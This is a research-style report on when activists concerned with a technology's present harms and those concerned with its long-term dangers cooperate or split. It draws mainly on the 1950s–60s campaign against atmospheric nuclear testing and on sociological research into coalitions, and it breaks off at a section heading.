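# When campaigners against a technology's present harms and its long-term risks cooperate or split

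## Who are the two camps, and what counts as cooperation?

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested nuclear bombs in the open air, and opponents gave two different reasons for stopping the tests. Some pointed to fallout, the radioactive dust that an explosion throws into the atmosphere. Cows ate one of its components, strontium-90, with their grass, and people then drank it in milk, as History News Network describes. Because strontium behaves chemically like calcium, children stored it in their bones and teeth. Other opponents worried more that each test helped a government build better bombs, and that the competition to build them could end in a war that would destroy whole countries.

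Other technologies and products also raise both immediate and long-term concerns. Pesticides sickened farmworkers and built up in wildlife. Power stations pollute the air nearby and warm the planet. In artificial intelligence, one community of researchers studies immediate problems such as privacy and biased algorithms, and another studies the risks of superhuman systems, according to *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. Campaigners on the two sides sometimes work together, sometimes ignore each other and sometimes fight. Which they do can affect how much others listen to them. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) warn that policymakers may come to treat a divided community of experts as just more interest groups.

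### The two camps

The near-term-harm camp consists of groups mainly concerned with damage that a technology is already doing to identifiable people or places, and the long-term-risk camp of groups mainly concerned with a larger danger that has not yet happened, such as nuclear war, severe warming or loss of control over AI.

Two texts from the mid-1950s are nearly pure examples of the two camps. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands dropped fallout on 23 Japanese fishermen, 236 islanders and 28 American weather staff. A small political group in New York responded by handing out about 20,000 copies of a leaflet, *Stop the Bomb*. In it, Bookchin (1954) wrote that war might come some day, but the poisoning of land, sea and air was "occurring here and now". A year later, Russell and Einstein (1955) gave priority to preventing war. In the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto*,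 they urged governments to settle their conflicts peacefully and so avoid "universal death".

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are convenient but somewhat misleading. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that AI researchers use each label to cover several separate matters, including when a harm occurs, how well people understand it and how large it is. They argue that people who picture two opposed camps then misjudge what the other side believes. With older technologies, too, the labels mix differences in when the harm comes, how certain it is and who bears it.

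How soon a danger might arrive is a poor guide to which camp was mainly concerned with it. Nuclear war could have come at any moment. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, President Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, both realised afterwards how near they had come to nuclear war. Some of the damage from fallout, meanwhile, lay generations ahead. The scientists who signed *An Appeal by Scientists to the Governments and People of the World* (1957) expected radiation to harm human heredity, so that more children would be born with serious defects long after the tests had ended. Judged by timing alone, war might have been the near-term danger, but it was the main concern of the long-term-risk camp because it was larger and less certain than the harm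 from fallout.

Instruments could detect fallout, and in 1959 radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States, but it was uncertain how much illness such amounts would cause. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, insisted that the increase in radioactivity at home was far too small to hurt people, animals or crops. Bookchin quoted this statement to attack it. Groups in the near-term-harm camp may therefore still have to prove the harm before anyone will act on it. People who feared nuclear war had a different difficulty, since no two nuclear powers had ever fought one and nobody could measure its likelihood.

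The third difference, who suffers, has more to do with politics. Fallout landed unevenly. The paediatrician Ruth Etzel recounts that people in southwestern Utah, who were exposed to dust from the Nevada tests, worried about their families' health, and that a St. Louis newspaper reported that the city's milk had some of the country's highest levels of strontium-90. Such people can be identified, and they can testify or sue. Anyone could be a victim of a future war, but no one is yet, which may be why scientists and philosophers did so much of the talking on the potential victims' behalf.

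The camps differ in emphasis, and plenty of people and groups belong to both. The chemist Linus Pauling's 1957 scientists' appeal made one demand, an international agreement to stop testing, and justified it by both present harms and long-term risks. In the same year the American Academy of Pediatrics set up a committee on radiation, and Etzel names fallout and fear of nuclear war as the two motives. Environmental activists, scientists and pacifists founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, that year too, according to EBSCO's *National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE)*. Its leaders used whichever argument suited the occasion, and could shift emphasis within weeks. In April 1958 they ran a newspaper advertisement warning of harm to thousands of babies, as Time's *How Sane the SANE?* reported with some scorn. That same month they produced a two-page text,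 *Nuclear Bombs can Destroy U.S. in War* (1958), and used the second half of its title to add that tests were endangering health "right now".

### Coalition, legislative window and shared remedy

Following *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017), a review of the sociological research, this report defines a coalition as separate organisations pooling resources for a shared goal. The loosest form is the event coalition, in which groups join for a single protest, as many did against the World Trade Organization in Seattle in 1999. The most formal are named alliances that last for years. Even a short-lived coalition takes work. *Coalitions of Contention* (Levi and Murphy, 2006), a study of the Seattle protests, describes coalitions as arrangements whose members have to keep managing their conflicts.

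People can also cooperate without a coalition. Pauling wrote the 1957 appeal with help from the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon, and more than 2,000 American scientists soon signed it. Pauling (1957) told a colleague in a letter that "no organization was involved". SANE was one organisation that contained both camps. Allies can also merge. In the 1980s SANE worked alongside the campaign for a freeze on new nuclear weapons, and the two merged in 1987 (EBSCO).

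A legislative window is a limited period in which a law or treaty on the subject can pass. The idea adapts the "policy window" of the political scientist John Kingdon, who in 1984 described policymaking as three streams (problems, proposed solutions and politics) that run separately most of the time. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the window as an often brief chance to join the streams, usually with a push from someone who has invested time and money in a particular change. Kingdon wanted to explain how a subject gets onto the agenda. A legislative window is narrower because it concerns only whether a law or treaty passes.

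The test ban shows how suddenly such an opportunity can appear. Diplomats began negotiating in 1955 and made little progress for years. In July 1963, after the Cuban crisis, they took twelve days in Moscow to agree on a ban that excluded underground tests. Kennedy (1963), in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, asked the senators to "move swiftly to make the most of the present opportunity". That kind of deadline puts pressure on rival camps to choose between backing an imperfect measure together and holding out for a better one at the risk of getting nothing.

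A shared remedy is a measure that reduces both the near-term harm and the long-term risk. Kennedy presented the test ban as one that would both slow the arms race and curb pollution of the atmosphere. People who back such a measure need not agree on why. Stix and Maas borrow a term from constitutional law, "incompletely theorized agreement", for cases in which people agree on a practical step and set aside their deeper dispute because it is unlikely to end soon and the problem is urgent. A shared remedy is similar but doesn't require an agreement, since the measure may serve both camps even if they never speak to each other.

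A small change in a proposal can make it serve only one camp's aims. A government that tested only bombs with little fallout would have protected milk from contamination but continued the arms race. In 1954 Bookchin quoted Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, on the damage that radiation could do to genes. In 1958, after Soviet successes with missiles, Time reported that Rabinowitch, a longtime supporter of controlled disarmament, saw no convincing reason to oppose tests of defensive weapons with reduced fallout.

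### The outcome scale

Dealings between the two camps fall into three broad outcomes.

- Joint campaign: people from both camps press together for the same measure, as opponents of fallout and of the arms race did for a test ban.
- Parallel work: each camp pursues its own aims and leaves the other alone. Van Dyke and Amos give an example from another field, in which feminist organisations in Berlin never joined a strike by day-care workers because they were busy with other issues.
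- Open opposition: one camp tries to defeat what the other proposes. In California, environmental justice groups, which oppose the concentration of pollution in poor and minority communities, sued the state over a carbon-trading plan that large climate organisations supported.

The record of each outcome needs to include how long it lasted, because camps move along the scale. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) divide AI research more finely, into four modes: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalized coexistence and critical bridging. Disengagement and coexistence both amount to parallel work, because the groups don't campaign together. Disengaged groups avoid discussing their differences, while coexisting groups attend the same conferences but talk past each other.

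Whether the camps cooperated, whether the cooperation lasted and whether it achieved anything are separate questions, and Van Dyke and Amos treat them separately. Their examples show that the way a coalition ended doesn't settle whether it did any good. A network of trade unions and environmental groups in Wisconsin collapsed after ten years, partly because the unions were providing less staff and support. An American antiwar coalition broke up because the Democrats won the White House and many members felt that the threat had gone.

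Achievement is the hardest of these to trace to cooperation. Stix and Maas argue from history that experts have more influence on policy when they act together. They contrast the scientists whose agreement in opposing missile defences helped prepare the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 with the nanotechnologists whose public quarrel in 2003 may have lost their field a chance to shape policy. The contrast is suggestive, but the examples are few and the two fields differed in many ways besides how united they were. Results also depend on whose aims one counts. The 1963 treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere but allowed underground tests if the debris stayed inside the testing country's borders. This gave people worried about fallout in milk most of what they had asked for, while people worried about war got what Kennedy himself called only "a first step".

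### The six histories

Six histories can be compared in these terms. Each concerns one technology or product, involves two camps that left documents, and has an outcome with a known date.

| History | Harm already under way | Larger danger ahead | Dated outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the open air | Fallout in food and bodies | Nuclear war | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 |
| Nuclear power and nuclear weapons | Radiation from reactors and uranium mines | Nuclear war | Joint campaigns in the late 1970s, separate ones in the early 1980s |
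| Survivors of nuclear testing and disarmament campaigners | Illness and contaminated land | Renewed use of nuclear weapons | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 |
| Pesticides | Poisoning of farmworkers | Lasting damage to wildlife | American ban on most uses of DDT, 1972 |
| Carbon trading | Dirty air in poor and minority neighbourhoods | Severe warming | California's carbon market, in force from 2013 |
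| Tobacco | Disease among present smokers | A new generation of smokers, and an industry free to recruit them | National settlement proposed in 1997, dead in the Senate by 1998 |

Tobacco fits least neatly, since the danger ahead is largely more of the harm already under way.

The six cases are not fully independent, because the three nuclear histories overlap in people and organisations. SANE, for example, was active in both the 1950s and the 1980s. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether a condition such as generous funding or a shared remedy produced an outcome or only accompanied it. Requiring documented camps probably also leaves out much parallel work, because groups that ignore each other write little about doing so. In AI research, where Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could measure this by counting papers, 95.4 percent of the papers showed disengagement.

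Most of the six are also American. The 2017 treaty is the main exception, and the movement against nuclear tests had large organisations in Britain and Japan too. In the United States, a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, campaigners readily go to court, and private foundations pay for much of their work. Rival camps in a country without those conditions might have found it easier to cooperate, or had less reason to try.

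## What does research on coalitions say brings rival groups together?

Much of the research on coalitions consists of case studies, in which a sociologist interviews an alliance's members or reads its papers to work out why it formed. Van Dyke and Amos sorted the causes that researchers report into five factors: social ties; organisational structure; ideology, culture and identity; the institutional environment; and resources. Some of their examples are alliances between groups that opposed the same thing for different reasons, though they didn't look specifically at groups divided over present harms and future dangers.

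### The five factors

Social ties help groups cooperate because people find it easier to work with those they already know. Corrigall-Brown and Meyer studied Win Without War, a coalition against the American war in Iraq. They found that past collaborations and the personal connections of five activists explained which organisations joined. A bridge builder, meaning a person or organisation with ties to both camps, can vouch for each side to the other. The feminist organisations in Berlin that stayed out of the day-care workers' strike had no bridge builder to argue the workers' case. The effect of ties is hard to separate from the effect of agreement, though, since activists tend to know people who think as they do.

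An organisation's structure affects whether it can spare anyone for joint work and whether its members will see that work as relevant to them. Brian Obach, who studied labour unions and environmental organisations, found alliances least likely among groups with narrow goals and most likely among those with a wide range of concerns, according to *Alliance Building across Social Movements* (Beamish and Luebbers, 2009). *Coalition work among environmental groups*, a survey of group leaders, found that groups were more likely to join coalitions if they had professional leaders with ties to other organisations.

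*Crossing categorical boundaries*, an analysis of American protests from 1960 to 1995, found that organisations were less likely to take up another movement's claims when their own movement agreed closely on its core claims. A united camp may therefore be a less promising ally than a divided one.

Ideology, culture and identity cover what groups think is wrong, how they think people should act on it and whom they see as their own kind. American suffragists and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which campaigned against alcohol, at first kept apart because they disagreed about the roles of men and women. McCammon and Campbell found that the two began working together after the suffragists changed their rhetoric and argued that women had special knowledge to bring to politics, so a group can make itself easier to ally with by changing how it argues.

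The institutional environment includes threats, opportunities and the way a government divides up its work. In *Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement*, Staggenborg (1986) found that American abortion-rights organisations came together both when they stood to lose something, such as Medicaid money for poor women's abortions, and when they stood to gain, as when states cut back their anti-abortion laws.

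Van Dyke (2003), in *Crossing movement boundaries*, examined protest by American college students from 1930 to 1990 and found that the kind of alliance groups formed depended on how powerful their opponent was. Hostile counterdemonstrators or university administrators drew together groups within one movement. The Reagan administration, a much stronger opponent, drew together groups from different movements, according to the summary in ORS Impact's *Factors that Support Coalition Formation* (2025). Organisations that worked on many issues, such as Students for a Democratic Society, helped to build alliances across movements.

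Government structure can also discourage potential allies from cooperating. Obach argues that because the US government handles labour and environmental protection as separate policy areas, unions and environmental groups cooperate less, even on issues that interest both.

The last factor is resources, mainly money and staff time. Each partner may want what the other has. Chung described an alliance in Los Angeles in which Korean immigrants had more money and African Americans had more experience of organising. But a weaker partner may change its demands to win a stronger one's support. The Ogoni, an indigenous people of the Niger Delta, played down their main demand, for indigenous rights and autonomy, and stressed pollution and economic exploitation to win the support of organisations such as Greenpeace and the Sierra Club. Foundations can influence the groups they fund in a similar way,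 which sociologists call channelling.

### Which factors matter most?

In 2010 Holly McCammon and Nella Van Dyke compared the published case studies to find out which factors mattered most. They used qualitative comparative analysis, in which the researcher records whether each condition, such as aligned ideologies or a threat, was present in each case, then looks for the combinations that recur where coalitions formed. A condition is necessary if no coalition formed without it, and sufficient if a coalition formed wherever it was present.

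Coalitions often formed when resources were plentiful and the groups' ideologies were compatible, and sometimes compatible ideologies were enough by themselves. In *Rethinking Coalitions*, Whittier reports that, in the same analysis, coalitions needed either aligned ideologies or a threat to the groups' goals. Whittier also reports that a threat could activate existing social ties but did not bring together groups with deep ideological differences.

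These results depend on what the original researchers chose to study and record. The published cases, like the six histories, mostly leave out alliances that nobody attempted, so they probably overstate how often favourable conditions lead to cooperation.

In some single cases, threats appear to have more power to unite groups than they do in the comparison. Chapters of the National Organization for Women in Cleveland had divided along class lines, but they united when opponents of abortion tried to close local clinics. The case shows that a threat can overcome differences of status. But the chapters belonged to the same organisation and wanted the same thing, so it is much less certain that a threat can overcome a disagreement about what the problem is.

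### Do allies have to agree?

The American campaign for pure food, which led to the Food and Drug Act of 1906, is evidence that allies don't have to share an ideology. The Farmers' Alliance in the West blamed big business in the East. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union argued that impure food caused diseased appetites, which led to drinking. The National Consumers' League appealed to women as protectors of the household.

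Haydu (2012), in *Frame Brokerage in the Pure Food Movement, 1879–1906*, argues that these differences widened the coalition and helped to pass the law. Women's groups did much of the reframing. They presented the issue in the language of motherhood, which brought in new supporters and tactics. The breadth of the alliance was not the only reason the law passed, however. Congress had considered several earlier bills without passing any, and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had just caused an outcry over meat packing.

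Van Dyke and Amos argue that the amount of agreement a coalition needs depends on how closely its members work together. Groups that only support the same bill can have different reasons for supporting it, but groups that meet regularly and plan events together have to agree on what to do and how to present it. A formal antiwar coalition in the Netherlands had trouble mobilising people because its members quarrelled over both, and Benford found similar disputes over framing among opponents of nuclear weapons. Their explanation is plausible, but Van Dyke and Amos arrived at it by reconciling existing studies, and it still needs testing on other cases.

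In one such case, in Boston, close partners started with different reasons and developed common ones. In 2003 residents of Roxbury, a poor and largely African American district, began opposing Boston University's plan to build a high-security laboratory there for research on dangerous germs. They feared for their safety and saw the choice of site as racism. Peace groups from outside the district joined them, mostly because they saw the laboratory as part of a military expansion after the September 2001 attacks and as a violation of weapons agreements. Beamish and Luebbers interviewed 94 people involved in the dispute, 62 of them from the coalition.

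The partners soon clashed over tactics. Peace activists drafted a state bill to regulate the laboratory, and residents objected that regulating it meant accepting it. After long discussion, the coalition voted to focus mainly on pressuring city politicians. It would still pursue legislation as a second effort, but now to stop the laboratory altogether. Residents canvassed and protested, while the outsiders gathered experts' signatures and wrote for newspapers. Dividing the work this way left them with fewer decisions to make together.

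The outsiders had also accepted that the residents' grievance came first. Those who ignored this did not stay in the coalition, which expelled the leader of one antiwar group after a dispute over fundraising. The motives of those who stayed began to converge. Many outsiders came to see the laboratory as an injustice to Roxbury. One resident had told the university that she objected mainly to the laboratory's location. In 2006 she said that she did not want it in anyone else's community either, because she could see no use for it except weapons of mass destruction.

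By 2009 construction had gone ahead, but lawsuits had so far kept the building from operating at the highest security level. This is a single case, and the evidence that trust grew comes mostly from people who remained. Paul Lichterman had earlier watched American greens and campaigners against toxic waste fail to form a similar alliance. The greens treated activism as personal expression, while the anti-toxics groups treated it as loyalty to a community, and neither adjusted enough.

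Opposed ideologies limit cooperation more than different reasons do. In the 1980s, American feminists campaigned against pornography because they thought it oppressed women, and religious conservatives did so because they thought it undermined sexual morality. Both supported an Indianapolis ordinance that treated pornography as a violation of women's civil rights. After the courts found it unconstitutional, conservatives went back to obscenity and zoning laws, which the feminists opposed.

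Whittier counted the outside briefs in the eight pornography cases that the Supreme Court heard between 1981 and 1991. Religious conservative organisations filed eleven in favour of tighter restrictions, and antipornography feminist organisations filed none. She calls movements like these "collaborative adversarial movements", meaning that they share a goal but oppose each other on most other things. Their limited cooperation depended on a particular measure that both could support, and it ended when that measure was lost.

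### Does scarcity make groups pool resources or compete?

A shortage of money can lead a group to share costs with others or to guard what it has. Research supports both effects, but more of it finds that coalitions are more likely when resources are abundant. Van Dyke and Amos cite ten works with this finding. Groups with few resources tend to focus on their own survival. ORS Impact cites a comparison of lobbying in the United States and the European Union, which found that coalitions helped poorer groups achieve more with limited resources, but that advocates from medium-sized and large organisations were more likely to join one.

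Staggenborg's work suggests that abortion-rights groups found even small ideological differences hardest to bridge when they were competing for resources and success looked remote. Donors gave more when the movement had a chance of victory or faced a serious loss. A threat or an opportunity can therefore help a coalition both by giving its members a common task and by easing their competition for money.

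A society-wide crisis can affect groups differently from a shortage of funds within a group. Political and economic crises in Argentina led some women's groups to set aside differences of ideology and identity and work together. The crises gave them a shared grievance, which a drop in donations might not have done.

A coalition can also compete with new groups. *Coalitions and The Development of The Global Environmental Movement* (2006) found that as coalitions multiplied among international environmental groups, people became less likely to start new organisations. One possible reason is that coalitions absorb money and attention that newcomers would need.

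### Why do coalitions end?

Coalitions often end when the threat that produced them appears to recede. The best-documented example is the American movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which shrank between 2007 and 2009. Heaney and Rojas (2011), in *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention*, used 5,398 surveys of demonstrators, along with interviews and observation, to explain the decline. They surveyed demonstrators at 27 protests and interviewed 40 movement leaders, according to *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011), a University of Michigan press release.

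Democrats made up 37 percent of participants in antiwar protests in January 2009, when Barack Obama became president, but only 19 percent that November. The share belonging to third parties rose from 16 to 34 percent over the same period. The movement's largest and broadest coalition collapsed, leaving smaller and more radical ones. The wars had not ended, and Obama had escalated the one in Afghanistan, but many Democrats had been protesting against Republican leadership as much as against war.

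However, the decline began before Obama's election. ZNetwork's *It's the blind partisanship* quotes a later book in which Heaney and Rojas say that the largest rallies began shrinking in 2007, soon after the Democrats won control of Congress. That timing still fits an explanation based on party loyalty. But surveys taken at protests record only the people who came, so the researchers had to infer from other evidence why the rest stayed at home.

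Loss of resources is another common reason coalitions end. It helped to end the Wisconsin network of unions and environmental groups, as did ideological differences and poor communication. Over ten years of contact, Obach saw the members influence one another and take up issues on which they had previously had no position, but they still had no other way to pay for the work.

Cooperation can also become harder when an issue on which groups already disagree becomes more important. Feminists for Life, which opposed abortion, had worked with the National Organization for Women on the Equal Rights Amendment and against domestic violence. This cooperation was possible partly because feminist organisations did not often discuss abortion in the early 1970s. After the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, the issue became so central to feminism that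 Feminists for Life had increasing difficulty finding partners.

### Predictions to check against the histories

Newer research mostly adds to the five factors rather than overturning them. ORS Impact's 2025 scan of the literature groups much the same material under six headings, including separate ones for outside shocks and key individuals. The scan is more useful as a guide to the literature than as evidence, because its researchers used AI search tools to help find the studies and listed Sweden as the setting of one whose title refers to Swiss drug policy.

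In a 2021 study of policy in South Africa, Malkamäki and colleagues found that agreement on a policy instrument did not by itself produce a coalition, because people supported or opposed the same instrument for conflicting reasons. Two camps that would both benefit from a measure may therefore only work for it separately.

Taken together, the research suggests six predictions about the histories.

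- Bridge builders should be active before a joint campaign starts. If ties between the camps appear only afterwards, they were a result of cooperation and not its cause.
- A shared threat should unite camps that already have some contact and compatible aims. It should do little for camps whose ideologies are opposed.
- Camps with different reasons should manage a loose alliance around one bill or treaty. In a closer coalition the same differences should cause quarrels, unless the partners divide the work or come to share each other's concerns.
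- Cooperation over a shared remedy should weaken once the measure passes, fails or changes so that it serves only one camp.
- Joint campaigns should be more common when money is growing, and disputes should sharpen when both camps depend on the same limited funds.
- A coalition should lose members when they feel safer, even if the danger is as great as before.

The prediction that threats bring rival groups together is the easiest to confirm in hindsight. Researchers have linked coalitions to threats, to opportunities and to mixtures of the two, and a historian can find a threat or an opportunity in almost any year. To test the prediction fairly, researchers have to include threats that produced no alliance and find out what the campaigners themselves feared at the time.

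## How did fear of fallout and fear of nuclear war produce the 1963 test ban, and what followed?

Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear devices in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American papers. People who feared fallout and people who feared nuclear war could both object to every test. They campaigned together for about six years and helped win the 1963 treaty, but much of the campaign had disappeared within a year of its signing.

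### How fallout reached people

Clouds from nuclear explosions carried strontium-90 into the stratosphere, and rain and snow gradually brought it down. Wheat and other crops absorbed it from the soil, so people consumed it in those foods as well as in milk. The Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and volunteers in St. Louis, estimated in its public booklet *Baby Tooth Survey* that about half of the strontium-90 people consumed came from milk.

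Fallout contained more than 100 radioactive substances, but researchers focused on strontium-90. It takes 28.7 years to lose half its radioactivity, and its radiation can reach the bone marrow, where the body makes blood cells (Mangano, 2011, *Incisors in the heartland*).

In 1957 Pauling predicted that the tests already conducted would cause a million early deaths and leave 200,000 children with serious mental or physical defects, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner in Foreign Policy In Focus. Despite the Atomic Energy Commission's public assurances, its own studies had raised questions about strontium-90 in food. A federal study finished in 2001 tentatively linked fallout to more than 11,000 American cancer deaths. By then many people exposed to fallout had spent years seeking compensation.

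A complete test ban would have addressed both fears. It would have ended the contamination, and it would have slowed the arms race because engineers need tests to find out whether a new design works. Even the ban's opponents accepted that it would hold back weapons development. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed services, argued that the country could keep its lead only through "an energetic test program in all environments". A ban that exempted underground tests would still keep nearly all the fallout out of people's food, but it would let weapons laboratories keep testing.

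### Who joined the campaign

SANE, the most important American group, grew out of a meeting of pacifists and opponents of testing in Philadelphia in April 1957. Its chairmen were Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, and Clarence Pickett of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation. That November, 48 people signed its first newspaper advertisement. They asked for an immediate halt to nuclear explosions and for United Nations control of outer space, as The Harvard Crimson's *Professors Request End of Arms Race* (1957) reported. By mid-1958 SANE had about 25,000 members and more than 100 chapters, according to EBSCO.

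SANE's best-remembered advertisement showed Benjamin Spock, the country's most famous children's doctor, frowning at a small girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried". But SANE also campaigned on the arms race as a whole. In May 1960 it filled Madison Square Garden in New York for a rally that drew 20,000 people, according to the University of Pennsylvania Libraries' *SANE, Inc. Greater Philadelphia Council (Pa.) Records*. In the rally programme (SANE, 1960), a group of liberal doctors listed fallout among the causes of an unsolved public health hazard, and a network of women's clubs asked women to vote for candidates who would outlaw the testing and production of nuclear weapons.

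The Committee for Nuclear Information, founded in St. Louis in 1958, focused on supplying facts. A federal report had described the area as a "hot spot" for radioactivity, which alarmed Commoner, Condon and several of their colleagues at Washington University. The committee had 185 founding members, including 93 women and 36 doctors, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia.

Its best-known project followed a suggestion by the biochemist Herman Kalckar, who pointed out in 1958 that baby teeth would preserve a record of the strontium-90 a child had absorbed. Volunteers handed out forms through schools and libraries, and children who sent in a tooth received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The project eventually collected more than 300,000 teeth. The US Public Health Service helped pay for the work with a $197,454 grant for a laboratory, so campaigners could use research funded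 by one part of the government against another part.

In 1963 the committee announced that children's uptake of strontium-90 had risen thirty-fold since 1951. Mangano gives a fifty-fold rise between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963. By either estimate, children across the city had bomb debris in their bodies. Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University, presented the survey's results to the Senate in support of the treaty. The researchers had measured exposure but did not investigate whether it made the children ill.

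Women Strike for Peace began with a one-day protest on 1 November 1961, two months after the Soviet Union resumed testing. An estimated 50,000 women took part in 60 American cities, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*. Their slogan, "End the Arms Race—Not the Human Race", was about war, but they also demanded an end to atmospheric tests because of the fallout.

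Several people had ties to more than one of these groups. Pauling, Commoner and Condon worked together on the 1957 scientists' appeal before SANE or the St. Louis committee had taken its name. According to *Nuclear Protest Movements*, 11,000 scientists from 49 countries signed Pauling's 1958 petition for a test ban treaty, and he later became a sponsor of SANE. This supports the prediction that bridge builders are active before a joint campaign starts.

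There is less support for the prediction that a shared threat unites the camps. According to Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), a history of American attitudes to nuclear weapons, public opposition to testing fell when relations with the Soviet Union grew tense and rose when they improved. In late 1959, during a pause in testing, 77 percent of Americans wanted the pause to continue. Fear of war evidently led some people to want a stronger arsenal, so it could hurt the campaign as well as help it.

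### The charge of communist infiltration

In May 1960, six days before the Madison Square Garden rally, the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee held a hearing on allegations that communists had planned it. The transcript is titled *Communist Infiltration in the Nuclear Test Ban Movement*. Senator Thomas Dodd of Connecticut charged that communists had infiltrated SANE, and Cousins privately assured him that the organisation would deal with them. SANE's national board barred communists from membership, revoked the charter of the Greater New York committee and announced that SANE was a "deliberately autocratic organization".

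Pauling and the veteran pacifist A. J. Muste resigned as directors, and SANE's student branch broke away. The quarrel was about whom to admit, who should decide and how far to go in satisfying a hostile senator. It did not divide people worried about fallout from people worried about war.

The concessions did not satisfy SANE's critics either. In 1961 Senator James Eastland repeated the accusation, citing nine chairmen of New York groups who had refused to answer questions about communism. SANE replied that it had already closed those groups, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Back SANE Against Eastland*. In December 1962 the House Committee on Un-American Activities held three days of hearings, mainly on Women Strike for Peace, and published them as *Communist Activities in the Peace Movement* (1963).

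The accusation weakened SANE, which lost many members, but the alliance survived and the wider campaign grew. New student groups formed at Harvard, Berkeley and Wisconsin, and in February 1962 a coalition of them brought 5,000 students to Washington. The accusation also left many younger campaigners with a low opinion of SANE, which mattered more after the treaty passed.

### Why the ban was only partial

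From 1958 the negotiators' main difficulty was detecting cheating. Other countries could easily detect explosions in the atmosphere, but a small underground explosion looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons, the force of 5,000 tons of TNT. The three governments then stopped testing and opened talks on a permanent ban.

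In January 1959 American scientists announced that, according to new data, far more earthquakes would be indistinguishable from explosions than the Geneva experts had thought. The United States would therefore need more inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet delegation objected, with good reason. Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and their work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years, as Burr and Montford describe.

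That same month John McCone, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested banning atmospheric tests and allowing underground ones until the two sides had solved the problem of detection. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought this politically impossible because the world would blame the United States for the failure to get a full ban. President Eisenhower nevertheless made a similar offer in April, which the Soviet Union rejected. McCone, who wanted to keep testing and developing weapons, had thus supported a partial ban years before campaigners celebrated one.

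The two sides came closest to a broader agreement in the spring of 1960. They had settled on a ban covering everything except small underground tests, which they would suspend for a period still to be decided. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and hopes of completing the deal at that month's Paris summit collapsed.

Under Kennedy, the argument narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year. The Americans had wanted 20, came down to between eight and ten, and were privately willing to consider six or even five. At the end of 1962, Khrushchev indicated he might accept two or three. He disliked having any foreign inspectors, and later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

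Cousins helped restart the talks. With Kennedy's approval, he met Khrushchev for more than three hours in December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, and carried messages between the two leaders for several months. Cousins also persuaded Kennedy to make a conciliatory speech, which he helped write and Kennedy gave in June 1963. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt, and then accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which he had previously refused.

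The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August. The Joint Chiefs agreed to support it after the White House accepted their conditions on further testing and on monitoring, and SANE campaigned for ratification. On 24 September the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

The treaty did not limit how many weapons a country could own or build. The signatories promised to work towards ending underground tests as well, but within a week of the signing the United States had begun a new series in Nevada. France and China did not join, and went on testing in the atmosphere.

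The treaty's effect on fallout was much clearer. In 1970 the amount of strontium-90 reaching the ground was 5 percent of what it had been in 1963, according to Delcoigne's *The Test Ban Treaty*, one of several essays published together for the treaty's tenth anniversary. In another, Sir Michael Wright, a former British negotiator, saw some truth in the joke that the treaty was really a "clean air bill", but recalled that most of the negotiators had thought of it as arms control.

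### What happened to the movement

Boyer's evidence for a decline after 1963 comes from opinion polls, magazines and the organisations themselves. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 16 percent did. Magazines also published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons.

The Student Peace Union had been "the largest radical student organization in the United States", in the words of a historian quoted in *The Campus Antiwar Movement That Came Before Vietnam* (2013). Hundreds of delegates had come to its earlier conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the organisation disbanded.

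The polls give only two readings, six years apart, so they can't show how much of the fall came after the treaty. Respondents were also naming the most urgent problem, so the figure for war could have dropped because they had become more worried about something else. The collapse of the Student Peace Union is better evidence because it came so soon after the treaty.

Boyer also points out that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. That comparison exaggerates the increase, because the country did no testing for almost three of the earlier years. In his anniversary essay, Frank Barnaby, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reported 304 American explosions in the eighteen years before the treaty and 261 in the ten years after it. That is about 17 a year before and 26 a year after. The earlier average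 is low partly because there were few tests before 1955, but the treaty did not reduce American testing by either count.

### Did the end of fallout dissolve the alliance?

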